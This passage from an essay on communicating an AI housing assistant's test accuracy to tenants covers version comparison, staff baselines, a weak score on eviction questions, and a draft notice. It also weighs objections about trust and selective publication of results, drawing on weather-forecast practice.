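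The overlap between the two intervals doesn't show that the versions are equally good. Because both versions answered the same questions, the office can learn more by counting the questions on which they differed. Suppose the new version solved 12 that the old one had failed, and failed 2 that the old one had solved. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The improvement is probably real, though "halved" is only a rough estimate of its size.

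Readers also need something to compare the score with. Suppose the office's own staff got 85 of the questions right. The skill formula used for hurricane forecasts puts the assistant's skill relative to the staff at 100 × (15 − 10) / 15, or 33%. With only 100 questions, a lead of five right answers could easily be luck, even though 33% sounds impressive. The report should also state who the staff were and whether they could look things up, because the assistant would look better against a trainee working from memory.

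An average can hide a weak spot. Suppose the 100 questions were divided evenly among five subjects.

| Subject | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Repairs | 20 |
| Rent payments | 19 |
| Moving out | 19 |
| Neighbours and noise | 19 |
| Eviction notices | 13 |

Seven of the ten errors were about eviction, where a wrong answer could cost a tenant their home. By the same reasoning as in the road-salting game, a tenant should check an answer about eviction if a mistake would be more than about three times as bad as the trouble of checking (20 / 7). For the other subjects, the threshold is about 27 times (80 / 3).

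The eviction figure is very uncertain, because 13 correct out of 20 gives an interval of about 43 to 82%. The lowest-scoring category also tends to look worse than it is. If the assistant were 90% accurate on all five subjects, its lowest score would still average about 82% by chance. The office should therefore test more eviction questions before drawing conclusions, and warn tenants in the meantime.

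A short notice for tenants could read as follows:

> We tested version 4 of the housing assistant in November 2026 on 100 questions that tenants had e-mailed to us in English. It got 90 right and 10 wrong. Version 3 got 20 of the same questions wrong, and our own staff got 15 wrong. On questions like these, version 4 is probably right between 83% and 94% of the time. Seven of its ten mistakes were about eviction. If you ask it about an eviction notice, we recommend calling us to check the answer.

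Some parts of the notice have support from trials, while others rest only on reasoning.

| Part of the notice | Support |
|---|---|
| Numbers right and wrong | Trials, indirectly. Framing changes choices, and people misread rain forecasts less often when they also saw the chance of no rain. |
| 95% interval | Mixed. People use ranges in weather forecasts well, but sometimes trust wide ones less. |
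| Advice to check eviction answers | Trials. Advice together with a probability improved road-salting decisions, and advice alone did little. |
| Admitting a weakness | One AI trial, by Ventura and colleagues, and only for ratings of single cases. |
| Staff's score | Reasoning, from the use of baselines in hurricane forecasting. |
| Kind of question | Reasoning. A score says little about questions unlike those in the test. |
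| Version and date | Reasoning. An old score may not describe the current system. |
| Worst subject and the cost of a mistake | Reasoning. An average hides both. |

None of the trials tested a complete notice like this one, and the parts could work less well together than separately. Mylne warns that too much information can overload people, which is a reason to put the interval formula and the full table on another page.

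### Objections

Honest reporting could lower trust in a useful system. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted an accuracy-first assistant less than an ordinary one, and some people distrust wide ranges. But lower trust is the right outcome if people expected too much. For example, the notice has worked if tenants guessed that the assistant was right 97% of the time before reading it and 91% afterwards. The World Meteorological Organization's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers* likewise recommends stating uncertainty so that users understand realistically how accurate a forecast is.

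The office would need to ask tenants for such a number to find out. Participants in Ventura and colleagues' study had trouble distinguishing their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or accuracy. A rating of "4 out of 5" also can't be compared with a test score.

A company that admits to ten errors in 100 may lose customers to a competitor that makes more errors but publishes nothing. Hurricane forecasters mostly avoid this problem because the National Hurricane Center scores the leading models on the same storms and publishes the results. Publishing scores for all AI assistants on a shared test would remove much of the disadvantage of reporting errors honestly.

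A second worry is that companies will use evaluation reports as advertising. Suresh and colleagues found that four kinds of information about a system all increased people's trust in its recommendations. Even a random heatmap raised trust, so detail may reassure people whether or not it is informative. A company can also choose which results to publish. If a system is right 85% of the time and the company runs ten tests of 100 questions each, its best score will average about 90 or 91. Publishing only that score would mislead readers about the system's accuracy, even though the score was reported correctly.

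Announcing the tests in advance and publishing every result would prevent this. The National Hurricane Center similarly scores all its official forecasts and reports the targets it missed. The notice to tenants is harder to use as advertising than a bare "90% accurate" because it includes the staff's score and the worst subject, but a company could still pick easy questions.

The hardest objection to answer is that reports won't reach people who judge by anecdote. Most of a statistic's effect on people's beliefs can fade within a day, while a story's effect lasts longer, and few tenants will read an evaluation before asking about a broken boiler. Weather forecasts include the chance of rain every time, so people don't have to remember it. The housing office could likewise show "7 of 20 test answers on this subject were wrong" beside each answer about eviction.

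The office could also give tenants better anecdotes by showing new users ten past answers, nine right and one wrong, alongside the correct answers. It would have to choose the mix deliberately, because if it picked ten answers at random for each user, about 35% of users would see no errors.
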